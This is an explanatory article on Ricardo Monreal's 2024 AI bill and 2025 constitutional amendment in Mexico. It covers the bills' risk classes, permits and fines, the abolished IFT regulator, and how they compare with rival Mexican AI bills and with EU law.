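# Reception and criticism of Ricardo Monreal's proposals to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico

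## What has Monreal proposed?

Ricardo Monreal Ávila, a politician from Morena, Mexico's governing party, has made two proposals to regulate artificial intelligence. As a senator, he presented a Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence on 27 February 2024 (the 2024 bill). As a deputy, he proposed a constitutional amendment on 19 February 2025 (the 2025 amendment) that would add artificial intelligence to Article 73, which lists the subjects on which the federal Congress may legislate. Mexico has no law written specifically for AI, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, so older, more general laws apply. For instance, the federal data protection law applies to a lender's credit-scoring model if it processes personal data, as it would to any other software.

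Monreal sat in the Senate from 2018 to 2024 and led Morena's group there for most of that time. He then moved to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where he again leads the party's group, as coordinator. He still held that post on 3 December 2026, when he was discussing with the party's national leadership whether to stand again in 2027, according to *Considera Monreal reelección como diputado* (Núñez, 2026). In June 2026 he was also president of the Chamber's Political Coordination Board, the Jucopo, according to *La 4T va a mantener la mayoría legislativa* (Escandón, 2026). On this board, the leaders of the parliamentary groups negotiate what the Chamber will take up.

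Monreal's initiatives carry more weight than most because he helps set the agenda, while most deputies have to persuade someone else to include their proposals. (An initiative is a bill or constitutional amendment as its author presents it, before any committee has acted on it.) In August 2026 he announced about 30 items for the coming session, as reported in El Imparcial's *Ricardo Monreal pide frenar las ambiciones personales en Morena* (2026). Morena and its allies also have a majority, and according to Periódico Zócalo's *Monreal defiende que Morena ejerza su mayoría en el Congreso*, he described using it as normal in any democracy.

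Monreal was already calling for AI legislation as a senator, before he took his post in the lower house. He told a press conference in Nuevo León, an industrial state in the north, that Congress had to legislate at once on information technology, AI, cybersecurity, digital platforms and robotics. Vocero reported that he had just met the state's industrialists, and that he called the voice of business indispensable to lawmaking.

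### How an initiative becomes law

A party leader's initiative goes through the same steps as anyone else's. In the Chamber of Deputies, the presidency refers it to a committee, and the Chamber's gazette publishes the referral. The committee then writes a dictamen, a report that approves, changes or rejects the initiative, and the presidency formally announces the dictamen before the full chamber votes. The Cámara de Diputados' *Diario de los Debates* (2025), the official record of debates, records both stages on 25 February 2025, when the presidency announced a dictamen on a change to the road safety law and referred that day's new initiatives to committees. An initiative normally goes no further without a dictamen, and many never receive one.

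If the chamber votes in favour, the text passes to the other chamber, where it again goes through committee and a vote. Once both have approved the same wording, the president publishes it in the official gazette of the federation and it becomes law. The process can start in either chamber. Monreal's 2024 bill began in the Senate and his 2025 amendment in the Chamber of Deputies.

Under Article 135 of the Constitution, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the members present in each chamber of Congress, and then the approval of a majority of the legislatures of the 31 states and Mexico City, or at least 17 of 32. State legislatures vote on amendments routinely. The Congreso del Estado de Sonora's *Minutas Federales* (2026) is a running list of the amendments that the federal Congress has sent to Sonora, with the committee responsible and the status of each.

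Monreal's two proposals also aim at different kinds of law. A federal law deals with matters that belong to the federation, and federal authorities apply it, as with the data protection law mentioned above. A general law is also an act of Congress, but it divides duties among the federation, the states and the municipalities, and the states then pass their own laws within its limits. Mexico's health and road safety laws work this way. Jesús Alberto Velázquez Flores, a deputy of the left-wing PRD, proposed a similar division for AI in May 2024. He wanted Congress to pass AI laws that set the bases on which the federation, the states, the municipalities and the boroughs of the capital would act, each within its own powers (Cámara de Diputados, *Piden facultar al Congreso de la Unión para expedir leyes*, 2024). If a city police force buys a face recognition system, a general law can give the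 city its own duties, while a federal law leaves the matter to federal authorities, so far as they have any power over it.

### The 2024 bill

The 2024 bill proposes a federal law to create a legal framework for developing, deploying and using AI systems in Mexico, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence, including AI authority governance*. (That database dates the bill 28 February, a day late.) Lawyers at the Mexican firm Basham summarised its main provisions a week after Monreal presented it. Their summary, *Bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico* (Athié Cervantes, Buerón Valenzuela and colleagues, 2024), explains that the law would bind providers located abroad if they offer services in Mexico or if the information their systems generate is used there. A foreign company that had never sought Mexican customers could therefore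 come under the law because a firm in Monterrey relied on its system's output. FairNow's *Overview* (2024), a guide from a seller of compliance software, lists users of AI systems, as well as developers and providers, among those with duties under the law.

What the law would demand of a system depends on its risk, and the bill has three classes: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal.

The bill forbids anyone to sell, distribute or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including prohibition of goods and services*. Under the bill, a system poses such a risk if it can cause severe physical or psychological harm, or if it identifies people by biometric data, such as the face or a fingerprint, without their consent.

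According to FairNow, developers may release a high-risk system only if they assess it thoroughly, keep it under human oversight and get the regulator's approval first. Low-risk systems face lighter monitoring and transparency requirements. All providers must keep monitoring their systems after launch and tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

The summaries differ on which AI systems need approval. The lawyers Athié Cervantes and colleagues say that anyone who wants to offer an AI system in Mexico, even a free one, needs the regulator's permission first. FairNow mentions the requirement only for high-risk systems. A student who wanted to put a free translation tool online would have to get permission first under the lawyers' reading, but under FairNow's only if the tool counted as high-risk. The lawyers' version is probably closer to the bill, since their firm advises on Mexican law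 and their summary expressly covers free systems, while FairNow wrote a general guide for prospective customers.

The regulator is the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), which at the time supervised telephone, internet and broadcasting companies. Under the bill, it would authorise AI providers and impose penalties. According to *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, by the consultancy Boutique Asuntos Públicos (2024), it would also supervise AI systems and settle disputes. A new National Artificial Intelligence Commission, made up of scientists, would advise the IFT. In these summaries, the Commission has no regulatory powers of its own, so the IFT would decide whether a system may enter the market.

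Fines run up to 10% of the offender's annual income. FairNow also lists a warning for a first minor breach and suspension of the system for severe or repeated breaches.

According to FairNow's summary, the bill also requires anyone who registers a work for intellectual property protection to label the parts that an AI generated, and it requires developers to get rights holders' consent before using protected material to train a system.

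Much of this has models abroad. Athié Cervantes and colleagues call the bill "greatly inspired" by the proposals then pending in the European Union and Chile. The EU's AI Act, which was not yet final when Monreal presented his text, sorts systems by risk too, but into four levels. Boutique Asuntos Públicos sets them out:

- unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, manipulation of behaviour, and remote biometric identification in real time;
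- high risk, such as biometric categorisation and critical infrastructure;
- limited risk, such as chatbots, with some duties of transparency;
- minimal risk, such as spam filters, with no duties at all.

Monreal's bill combines the EU's two lowest risk classes into one. If FairNow is right about the duties for low-risk systems, even a spam filter would be subject to some. The EU's ban on identifying people depends on whether it is done remotely and in real time, while Monreal's depends on whether the person has consented.

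The prior authorisation requirement seems closer to the Chilean bill than to EU law. EU law generally has companies check a high-risk system against the law's requirements before they sell it, rather than apply to a public authority for a licence. According to Diario Constitucional (2024), the Chilean bill creates a National Artificial Intelligence Commission within the science ministry to evaluate and authorise AI systems and to propose updates of the law to the legislature. Monreal's bill has a commission of the same name but gives the power to authorise systems to an existing regulator. The Chilean bill also bans systems of unacceptable risk and lists criteria for high-risk ones, so Monreal could have taken his risk classes from either source.

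### The 2025 amendment

A year later, in 2025, Monreal had moved to the Chamber of Deputies and proposed an amendment that would add two words, *inteligencia artificial*, to section XVII of Article 73. That section already lets Congress pass laws on information and communication technologies, broadcasting, telecommunications, the post and the use of federal waters. The new words would go between information technologies and broadcasting. Unlike his earlier proposal, the amendment has no risk classes, regulator or fines.

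The *Análisis técnico preliminar* by the Cámara de Diputados' support staff summarizes the initiative in one line, classes it under the strengthening of the legislature and records its referral to the Constitutional Affairs Committee. The staff found its form generally in order. One of their suggestions concerned the ellipses that stand for unchanged text, because Monreal's draft runs only to section XXXI and the article has a section XXXII.

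His main reason, set out in the Cámara de Diputados' *Gaceta Parlamentaria* (2025), is legal. Mexican authorities may do only what the law empowers them to do, and no section of Article 73 mentions AI. Monreal argues that the closest ones are too narrow. Section X covers commerce, so it would support rules on buying and selling AI but little else. Section XVII covers information technology, which he defines as the creation, storage and transmission of information. AI is broader, in his view, because it analyses information and makes decisions autonomously. Section XXIX-F covers science, technology and innovation, but he reads it as a power over investment, technology transfer and the national science system.

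He concludes from this that an AI law passed without an amendment could be challenged in court and might be found unconstitutional. Opponents could bring an action of unconstitutionality, which asks the Supreme Court to strike down a law, or individuals could file amparo suits, the Mexican remedy against acts that violate constitutional rights. Monreal presented his 2024 bill when Article 73 did not mention AI, so by his own later reasoning it would have been open to the same challenges.

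Monreal also gives reasons related to the economy and Mexico's place in the world. He cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI will contribute up to 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, and a report that AI use in 362 Mexican companies rose by 965%. He points to the EU's risk-based law, the White House's 2022 "AI Bill of Rights" and China's national strategy as signs that other countries are ahead in writing rules. He wants regulation to protect privacy and fundamental rights and to guard against algorithmic discrimination and job losses. He also wants it to promote what he calls technological sovereignty, by helping Mexico develop its own technology and depend less on foreign suppliers.

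Three transitional articles follow the change to section XVII. The amendment would enter into force the day after its publication. Once it is in force, Congress would have up to 90 calendar days to bring existing laws into line with it and up to 180 to pass a General Law on the Use of Artificial Intelligence. The decree specifies no consequence for missing either deadline. The 180-day deadline is slightly at odds with the explanatory part, where Monreal writes that Congress could "eventually" pass such a law.

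Monreal proposed a federal law in 2024, but his 2025 amendment would require Congress to pass a general law. Calling the law "general" is the amendment's only indication that the states and municipalities would have a role, since the new wording of section XVII does not itself divide any duties. Section XXIX-F, by comparison, expressly has Congress set the bases for coordination among the federation, the states and the municipalities.

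Monreal has said more about how that law would be drafted than about what it should contain. He promises an open dialogue with specialists and citizens, and plans to gather opinions from scientists and the digital sector through the federal science ministry and the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency. None of this appears in the decree, so Congress could meet the 180-day deadline without consulting anyone. Monreal also does not mention the 2024 bill as a starting point.

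He has also written a book, *Hacia una ley de inteligencia artificial en México* ("Towards an artificial intelligence law in Mexico"). In February 2026 he promoted a book of his on AI in a video he made with AI. 24 Horas (2026) quoted him as saying that the time had come to legislate and that countries had to create the conditions for using the technology responsibly. The newspaper did not report the book's recommendations, and in the remarks it quoted, Monreal did not commit to prior authorisation or any other rule in the 2024 bill.

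## Was the 2024 bill clear, enforceable and safe for innovation?

The 2024 bill left basic points unclear to providers, including which AI systems need a permit and whether a fine depends on a company's Mexican or worldwide income. It also put the IFT in charge, but Congress voted to abolish the IFT later that year. Athié Cervantes and colleagues, the Basham lawyers, commented directly on the bill. Much of the other relevant criticism was about other texts or AI policy in general.

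### Are its terms clear enough?

According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the bill bans AI systems that can cause severe physical or psychological harm. The limits of this ban are unclear. Read literally, it would cover a general chatbot, which can cause severe psychological harm if it encourages a suicidal user, even if nearly all its other conversations are harmless. A regulator would presumably read the ban more narrowly, but the provider has to decide whether to launch before it knows how narrowly. The EU's AI Act is more specific. For instance, it bans manipulative systems only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

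The ban on identifying people by biometric data without their consent is clearer, at least for companies. A bank could let customers log in with their face if they agreed. But the police cannot ask every passer-by for consent before a street camera scans the crowd, so the ban would end such scanning unless the bill makes an exception for public security. The published summaries do not mention one.

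State surveillance is a major concern of the experts and digital-rights groups who have written about AI in Mexico. In *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos*, Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024) called for rules on how the police, the armed forces and other state institutions use AI, to prevent mass surveillance and discrimination. Some of these experts had represented Mexico in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The paper was published in August 2024, six months after Monreal presented his bill, but its list of main recommendations does not mention the bill. The Mexican digital-rights organisation R3D also raised problems with the state's use of AI, though it was answering a questionnaire from a special rapporteur for freedom of expression, not reviewing Monreal's bill.

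For most companies, it matters more whether a system needs a permit even if it is not high-risk. It does according to the lawyers' summary, but not according to FairNow's. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including authorisation requirement for AI systems* gives the lawyers some support, since its title does not limit the requirement to high-risk systems. The disagreement does not prove that the bill itself is ambiguous, because FairNow's page is dated the day Monreal presented the bill, and its staff may have read the text in a hurry.

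The risk classes matter more if only high-risk systems need a permit, because a company that wrongly classes its system as low-risk could break the law by launching it. FairNow advises companies to classify their own systems, which leaves that risk with them. If every system needs a permit, the regulator sees each one before launch and can correct the mistake. A universal permit is more predictable in this respect, though it is also more burdensome.

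The two summaries also differ on the law's reach abroad. FairNow refers to systems that operate in Mexico or generate data there, while the lawyers say it is enough that someone in Mexico uses the output. If a translation company in Madrid runs its system in Spain and a client uses the text in Mexico, the law would cover the company according to the lawyers' summary, but probably not according to FairNow's.

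Academics at the Universidad Autónoma Metropolitana (UAM), a public university in Mexico City, mentioned Monreal's bill but did not assess it. *Análisis de la propuesta de la Ley para la Regulación Ética* (Mendoza Becerril and Silva López, 2024) listed it in a footnote as one of three AI initiatives and analysed the earliest one. The academics hoped to draw ethical standards from that initiative that others should take into account. Their signs of ethical AI include understandable algorithms, no discriminatory bias, accountability and privacy.

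Judging by FairNow's summary, Monreal's bill meets these standards only in part. The bill requires that loan applicants be told that a machine assessed their application. The summary also mentions a general duty of transparency, but it doesn't say whether applicants would be told why the machine turned them down.

Vague terms in a law are less of a problem if a regulator can define them later through general rules, and a law on a fast-changing technology may need that flexibility. The IFT had the power to issue such rules in February 2024, and the bill's scientific commission could have advised it on what counts as severe harm or high risk.

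### Would permits and fines hold back innovation?

Athié Cervantes and colleagues warned that a framework of authorisations and fines "could have an important effect" on the development and sale of AI systems in Mexico. They did not say outright that the effect would be harmful or estimate its size, but the obvious concern is that companies would launch later in Mexico, or not at all.

The bill would cover, for example, a foreign firm with an annual income of 500 million pesos that offers a free chatbot in Mexico, because it offers a service in the country. According to the lawyers, the firm would need the IFT's permission before launch, even though the chatbot is free. According to FairNow, it would need permission only if the chatbot counted as high-risk. Otherwise, it would mainly have to monitor the chatbot and tell users that they are talking to an AI.

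If the firm needs permission and launches without it, the maximum fine is 10% of its annual income, or 50 million pesos. This assumes that all its income counts, but the lawyers refer to the annual income of the "infringing entities" without saying whether this means Mexican or worldwide income. If only Mexican income counted, the maximum would be 2 million pesos if the firm earned 20 million in Mexico, and zero if the chatbot were its only Mexican business and brought in nothing. FairNow, however, describes the exact scale of the fines as unspecified and attributes the 10% figure to "some reports".

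In the EU, the same firm would not need a licence for an ordinary chatbot, but the AI Act would require it to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Even among high-risk systems, only some have to pass a check by an outside body before they go on sale.

The EU's fines can also be higher, however. The Act expressly uses worldwide turnover, and its top rate is 7%, for banned practices. The maximum fine for breaking the chatbot rule is 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. At 20 pesos to the euro, the firm in the example has an income of 25 million euros. If it counts as a small or medium-sized company, it risks a fine of up to 15 million pesos. If it has too many employees for that, it risks up to 300 million pesos, six times the maximum under Monreal's bill. The permit is therefore a clearer difference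 from EU law than the size of the fines.

Monreal's 10% rate is also high by the standards of Mexican telecommunications law. According to the law firm Galicia, the government's 2025 draft of a new telecommunications law raised the maximum fine for breaking the terms of a concession or authorisation to 6% of annual income, which would be 30 million pesos for the firm in the example. That fine was aimed at companies that mostly hold state concessions, while Monreal's could apply to someone who had put a free program online.

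How much a permit holds back innovation depends largely on how long it takes to get. A large company could easily wait two weeks, but after a year its product might be out of date. The lawyers' summary gives no deadline for the IFT to reply, and no rule on whether a provider would need a new permit each time it updated a system. Many providers update their systems every few months. Small developers would probably suffer most, because they are less able to pay for legal advice or wait for income.

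The argument for permits is that a regulator that acts only after launch may act too late. Fining a company whose system wrongly identified people as criminals does not undo their arrests. This argument is strongest for systems used by the police, hospitals and lenders, and much weaker for a free translation tool. Requiring permits only for high-risk systems would therefore keep most of the benefit with less burden. Monreal proposed this, if FairNow has read the bill correctly.

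Others favoured a lighter approach. Vocero reported that Isaac Alcalá, head of digital markets at the federal competition commission, spoke about AI policy in general at a Senate forum and called for the government, academia and industry to cooperate on training to support self-regulation and ethics in AI. Self-regulation would spare small developers the wait for a permit, but it would do little about a company that ignored its own rules.

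The industry association AIMX has warned that a reform of copyright and labour law, rather than the 2024 bill, could have unintended effects on innovation and legal certainty, though it did not oppose protecting artists. Commenting in 2026 on a bill by another Morena senator, Karina Ruiz, Basham warned that "regulation for its own sake may prove counterproductive". This was stronger than what its lawyers had said two years earlier, but it does not show that the firm had hardened its view of Monreal's text.

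In *Regulación*, a newspaper column of 13 July, Monreal Ávila (2026) answered the general objection that regulation holds back innovation. He called regulation more a compass than a brake, and the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. In his account, the societies that gained most from past technological revolutions built institutions that offered certainty, protected rights and created trust. He argued that innovation flourishes when there is a clear legal floor, that without rules power could end up in a few hands, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether automated decisions discriminate.

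The column defends the argument of Monreal's book on AI law. Its case for clear rules is a reasonable argument for having an AI law, but a weak defence of the 2024 bill, because it could equally support a bill with no general permit. A company can accept that rules help investment and still object to asking for permission before it launches a chatbot. The bill also provides little certainty if specialists cannot agree on who needs a permit.

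### Could the IFT have enforced it?

The IFT already had some expertise in AI when Monreal chose it as the regulator. A set of recommendations on AI for its governing board covered legislation and technical standards, and included UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics. The IFT's research centre had also published a study of AI and its economic effects. But the bill would have given the institute the different job of testing thousands of AI systems and deciding which could go on sale, including systems for medicine, banking and other fields far from telecommunications.

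The IFT's budget would have been a further problem if every AI system needed a permit. Supporters of abolishing the IFT and several other bodies put the money assigned to all of them at 32.3 billion pesos, according to the Senado de la República's *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Puntos Constitucionales, y de Estudios Legislativos*. That total includes the competition commission, the transparency institute and the energy regulators, so it does not show what the IFT could have spent on AI and is of little help in judging the size of the problem.

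President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the founder of Monreal's party, Morena, proposed abolishing the IFT in a constitutional reform that he sent to the Chamber of Deputies on 5 February 2024. Monreal presented his bill 22 days later, and it would have given the institute a large new task. This was less odd then than it looks now, because Morena and its allies did not yet have the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, and the reform might well have failed. The elections of June 2024 greatly strengthened them.

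Supporters of the reform argued that the autonomous bodies duplicated the work of ministries and served privileged groups. They said that moving the bodies' powers into the federal government would save money without weakening the work. Its drafters also argued that the reform was compatible with Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada, because competition rules for telecommunications and broadcasting would remain.

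Monreal helped to pass the reform that removed the regulator named in his own bill. He led Morena's deputies when the Chamber approved the reform on 20 November 2024, by 347 votes to 128. The Chamber then approved two sets of changes, one of them proposed by Monreal, by 332 votes to 119. His changes, which did not concern AI, added three transitional articles and made the federal executive responsible for fighting monopolies through a competition authority, which alone could set special competition rules for particular companies in telecommunications and broadcasting.

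The reform appeared in the official gazette on 20 December 2024. *Principios de libertad de expresión y derechos humanos como marco* (2025), a brief by the international digital-rights organisation Access Now, attributes the end of the IFT to the reform's change to Article 28 of the Constitution. The brief was written to assess the government's telecommunications bill, not Monreal's AI bill.

Congress then had to decide who would take over the IFT's work. President Claudia Sheinbaum's draft telecommunications law of 2025 gave many regulatory powers to the federal government's Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency. The draft met heavy criticism, and the final law created a new Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, attached to the agency but with technical independence. The Cámara de Diputados' record of the debate includes a statement by Monreal on the new law and motions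 by two opposition deputies to suspend the discussion. The commission now regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, the agency sets policy, and a separate antitrust commission handles competition.

Monreal's bill never became law, so the IFT never gained the AI powers in the bill and none of these bodies inherited them. If Congress passed the 2024 text unchanged, nobody would be there to issue permits or impose fines. Congress could easily replace the IFT's name with the new commission's, but the commission is less independent than the IFT was. That matters because the government buys and uses AI systems. If a ministry wanted face recognition cameras, it would be asking another part of the executive for permission.

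A legal difficulty also weakens the best defence of the bill's vague terms, which is that the regulator could define them later. The Constitution had expressly let the IFT issue general rules since 2013, but the 2024 reform removed that power, according to Universidad La Salle's *Comentarios a la Iniciativa de Ley en Materia de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión*. The *Comentarios* call it a serious error to transfer powers that rested on the old provision to an ordinary government body. They concern the 2025 draft and the digital agency, but much of their argument also applies to the new commission, because it too is part of the federal administration. A revised bill would have to spell out more itself or state clearly which rules the regulator may make.

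### An independent regulator and a slower law

In *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, José Ramón López-Portillo (2026) argued that Mexico should ideally have a new, independent body to coordinate, supervise and regulate AI, with its own resources, clear powers and academic support. The article appeared in the newspaper Excélsior on 18 November, when Congress was aiming to regulate AI by the end of the year. Monreal's 2024 bill offered some of this, since the IFT was autonomous and a commission of scientists would have advised it. But the reform Monreal helped to pass moved away from autonomous bodies, and creating a new one would partly reverse it.

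A regulator would need more than independence to be effective. Ricaurte and colleagues had already called for a national AI strategy with an action plan that names the responsible institutions, their budgets and the means of holding them to account. They also wanted ways to repair harm, and rules that make it possible to audit AI systems and trace how they work throughout their use. A permit only partly meets the demand for auditing and tracing, because a system can change or be put to new uses after approval. The 2024 bill requires providers to keep monitoring their systems, but the regulator would need staff to check the results.

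López-Portillo also warned that a hurried law can do as much harm as having no rules. In July, Monreal Ávila had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the legal debate was moving far too slowly for the pace of the technology. Both have a point, but the 2024 bill supports López-Portillo's. More time would not have saved the IFT, but it could have allowed lawmakers to settle who needs a permit and which income counts towards a fine.

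The EU spent almost three years on its AI Act. The European Commission presented the first draft in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024, two weeks after Monreal presented his bill. Plaza de Armas' *Regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el mundo* treats the length of the negotiations as a sign of how complex the subject is and recommends that Mexico study the process closely. Monreal's 2025 amendment would give Congress 180 days to pass a general law on AI.

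## How do the proposals fit among the other AI bills in Congress?

The law firm Covington counted more than 60 AI bills in the Mexican Congress between 2020 and early 2025, many of them much narrower than Monreal's proposals. In *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto*, Sanmiguel Sánchez (2025), a senator from the conservative opposition party PAN, described proposals ranging from penalties for making sexual videos to new government bodies that would follow the technology.

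Between April 2025 and August 2026, Congress received at least 15 other initiatives for a comprehensive AI law or a change to Article 73. Óscar Bautista of the Green party (PVEM), an ally of Morena, proposed one of the comprehensive laws, according to Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025). Gaceta Parlamentaria (2026) records two more, one from PAN deputies and one from two PRI deputies. All three are general laws, like the one Monreal's 2025 amendment calls for.

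The two chambers opened talks in September 2025 to align their AI proposals, as Mexico Business News reported. By June 2026, legislators had presented five more comprehensive laws.

### How do the rival laws differ?

The table compares the 2024 bill with four of the main rival bills. Gustavo Madero, of the Senate's small Plural Group, also presented an AI bill in 2023. Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of Morena's group under Monreal, proposed a federal AI law in April 2025.

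| Author | Party | Date | Who would be in charge | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyola Vera | PAN | May 2023 | Ethics council for AI and robotics | Official standards |
| Monreal | Morena | February 2024 | IFT | Permits and fines |
| Guerra Mena | PVEM | December 2025 | National AI Agency | Two risk classes and yearly evaluations |
| Ruiz Ruiz | Morena | February 2026 | A new agency | National AI strategy |
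| Senate AI commission | Several parties | April 2026 | National AI Authority | Three tiers of offences |

The bills differ most on who should be in charge. Loyola Vera's *Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica* proposed a council of 14 people from government, Congress, research, business and civil society. The council would guide the drafting of official standards and report breaches to another body. The bill sets no fines. The UAM academics analysed this bill instead of Monreal's.

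By contrast, *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Guerra Mena, 2025) would create an agency, a national centre to assist it, a council with a member from every state, a supervisory committee and a forum that meets monthly. In *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, Ruiz Ruiz (2026) also calls for a new agency, as part of a long-term national strategy.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to use a program that sorts job applications. Under Loyola Vera's bill, the chain would have to give the ethics council information about the program and follow any official standards. Guerra Mena's bill classes recruitment software as high-risk, and the supervisory committee would evaluate AI products, or the companies that use them, every year. Under Monreal's bill, the provider would need the IFT's permission before offering the program, at least if it counted as high-risk,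 so his is the only one of the three that would clearly stop a bad program before it rejected applicants.

Guerra Mena's bill is more lenient than Monreal's towards free software. It exempts open-source systems, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, unless they are high-risk or somebody seeks to profit from them. A student's free, open-source translation tool would therefore be exempt under her bill, but would need a permit under the Basham lawyers' reading of Monreal's.

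Her bill also makes AI itself an "electronic person" with obligations but no rights. The AI would have to obey the authorities and pay for the damage it causes, though it is hard to see how it could pay, since a program without rights cannot own money. A company might also argue that its software was liable instead of the company. Monreal's fines fall on companies, which is simpler and gives them a reason to prevent harm.

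The bills also conflict on biometric identification. Monreal's bans its use without a person's consent. Guerra Mena's has no class of unacceptable risk and lists biometric systems as high-risk, along with systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime.

In other respects the bills repeat one another, sometimes including their mistakes. Loyola Vera took his definition of AI from the dictionary of the Royal Spanish Academy, which calls it a scientific discipline that creates certain computer programs. Guerra Mena quotes the EU's definition in her introduction but uses almost the same dictionary definition in the law itself. That definition is less suited to a law, because a regulator has to supervise systems and companies rather than a discipline. Both senators' bills also draw on European work and promise a national plan or strategy. Guerra Mena lists 22 guiding principles, including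 transparency, human oversight and privacy. One stated aim of her law is to eliminate disinformation that could defame new technologies, which could threaten critics of AI if an agency took it literally.

The Senate's AI commission, chaired by Rolando Zapata of the PRI, moved more slowly. On 21 April 2026 it announced that it would submit a General Law to Regulate and Promote the Use of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Senate Commission announced General Law* (2026). The commission had consulted experts for ten months. El Cronista called the proposed law the first of its kind in Mexico, but Loyola Vera's bill came three years earlier and Monreal's came in 2024.

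The Senate text sorts offences into minor, serious and very serious. Very serious offences include using AI for cognitive, political or electoral manipulation against democratic principles, and operating autonomous systems that can cause people serious harm. This partly addresses a complaint about Monreal's bill, since a rule on electoral manipulation gives companies clearer guidance than a ban on anything that can cause severe psychological harm. But "serious harm" is still vague and could cover self-driving cars.

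The Mexican Academy of Communication proposed 58 changes to a Senate AI bill in 2026, but that bill was not Monreal's. The changes suggest how much work specialists thought the Senate bill needed, but they are not an assessment of either of Monreal's bills.

### How many times has Congress received the same amendment?

Monreal's 2025 amendment is even more similar to other proposals. In May 2024, Velázquez Flores of the PRD proposed giving Congress power over AI. Sanmiguel Sánchez dated her version 11 February 2025, eight days before Monreal presented his, but the Senate didn't stamp it until March. The table shows how the main versions differ.

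| Date | Author | Change to Article 73 | Deadline for new legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2025 | Monreal (Morena) | Adds "artificial intelligence" to section XVII, after information technologies | 180 days for a general law |
| March 2025 | Sanmiguel Sánchez (PAN) | Adds the same words to section XVII, after the post | None |
| 29 April 2025 | Moya and Döring (PAN) | Adds the same words to section XVII, after the internet | 180 days for whatever laws are needed |
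| 23 July 2025 | Reyes de la Torre (MC) | Adds a separate section with stated aims | 180 days for a general law |
| 26 November 2025 | Ortega (MC) | Same wording as Monreal's | 180 days for a general law |
| 7 January 2026 | García Romero (Morena) | Adds a separate section on how private developers train AI | 90 days for a general law |
| 3 March 2026 | Congress of Nuevo León | Adds general laws on AI and cybersecurity to section XXI | None |

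The position of the words "artificial intelligence" in section XVII should make no legal difference, so four of the seven versions give Congress the same power. Ivonne Ortega, of the opposition party Movimiento Ciudadano (MC), did not move the words. The Cámara de Diputados file on her initiative also includes them in the column for the current Constitution, as if Congress had already adopted the change.

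Moya and Döring presented the same text twice. The Cámara de Diputados filed it under the strengthening of the legislature in April, and under human rights when they presented it again on 20 November. Another initiative, listed in Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025) on 9 September, would change section XVII to cover AI "and related technology".

The other versions differ more. Irais Reyes de la Torre of MC would let Congress pass AI laws to guarantee human rights, legal certainty, equity and social welfare. According to the Cámara de Diputados file, her decree also requires Congress to involve academia, industry and civil society in drafting the general law. Monreal also promises consultation, but only in the explanation of his proposal, so her commitment is stronger.

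Rafaela García Romero's version is much narrower than that of Monreal, her group's leader. According to the Cámara de Diputados file, it would allow regulation of the training systems of private developers whose models provide digital information to government agencies and the public. This would cover a company that trains a chatbot, but probably not a city police force that builds its own face recognition system, because the police are not a private developer.

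Nuevo León's Congress put AI in section XXI, an odd place for it because the rest of the section deals with criminal law. But the text in the Cámara de Diputados file is better than Monreal's in one respect, because it expressly gives the federal Congress the power to pass *general* laws on AI.

Eruviel Ávila of the PVEM proposed the most ambitious version in August 2025, with co-signers from Morena, its ally the Labour Party (PT), MC and the PRI. It would change nine articles of the Constitution, according to the Cámara de Diputados. It would give Congress power over AI, define AI as a machine-based system, ban discrimination that results from AI and add AI to the technologies to which the state must guarantee access. It would also let the authorities use AI to prevent and investigate crime, as long as they respect human rights. If Congress passed both this amendment and Monreal's 2024 bill,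 the police could cite the Constitution against the bill's ban on identifying people without their consent. Monreal's two-word change avoids such conflicts but settles fewer questions.

Members of all six parties in the Chamber have now signed some version of the amendment, but they have said little about Monreal's. Sanmiguel Sánchez, Guerra Mena and Ruiz Ruiz do not mention his proposals when explaining their own, so the similar wording is better evidence of agreement on the goal than of support for him.

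Gabriela Jiménez presented another version in August 2026, 18 months after Monreal's and 16 months after proposing her own federal AI law (Gaceta Parlamentaria, 2025). Like Monreal, she had first proposed a law and then asked for the power to pass one. She justified the new proposal by complaining that legislators had presented many AI bills since 2023 and none had advanced (Reyes, *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*). Monreal's had not advanced either.

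Her main argument is that the states are already regulating AI on their own. Her initiative cites the Supreme Court to show that at least seven have passed AI legislation since 2024: the State of Mexico, Sinaloa, Querétaro, Michoacán, Oaxaca, Jalisco and San Luis Potosí. She warns that without federal authority, Mexico is heading for 32 parallel regimes. A company that sells the same hiring program across the country might then have to meet 32 sets of rules.

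Monreal's amendment could also solve this problem, so the problem does not fully explain why Morena needed another text. One difference is that Jiménez wants Congress to ask the state legislatures for proposals before it writes the AI law. She describes the new power as an alliance with them, not a replacement. Her approach may be partly tactical, since a majority of those legislatures would have to approve her amendment.

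### Does Congress already have the power?

All these initiatives are based on the assumption that Congress's power over AI is unclear, or at least open to dispute. The dispute starts from Article 124 of the Constitution, which reserves to the states and Mexico City any powers not expressly granted to federal officials. Sanmiguel Sánchez recalls that legislators had already debated whether Congress could legislate on AI. She wants an express power to remove any doubt and to clarify what belongs to the federation and what to the states, but she does not say that Congress lacks the power now.

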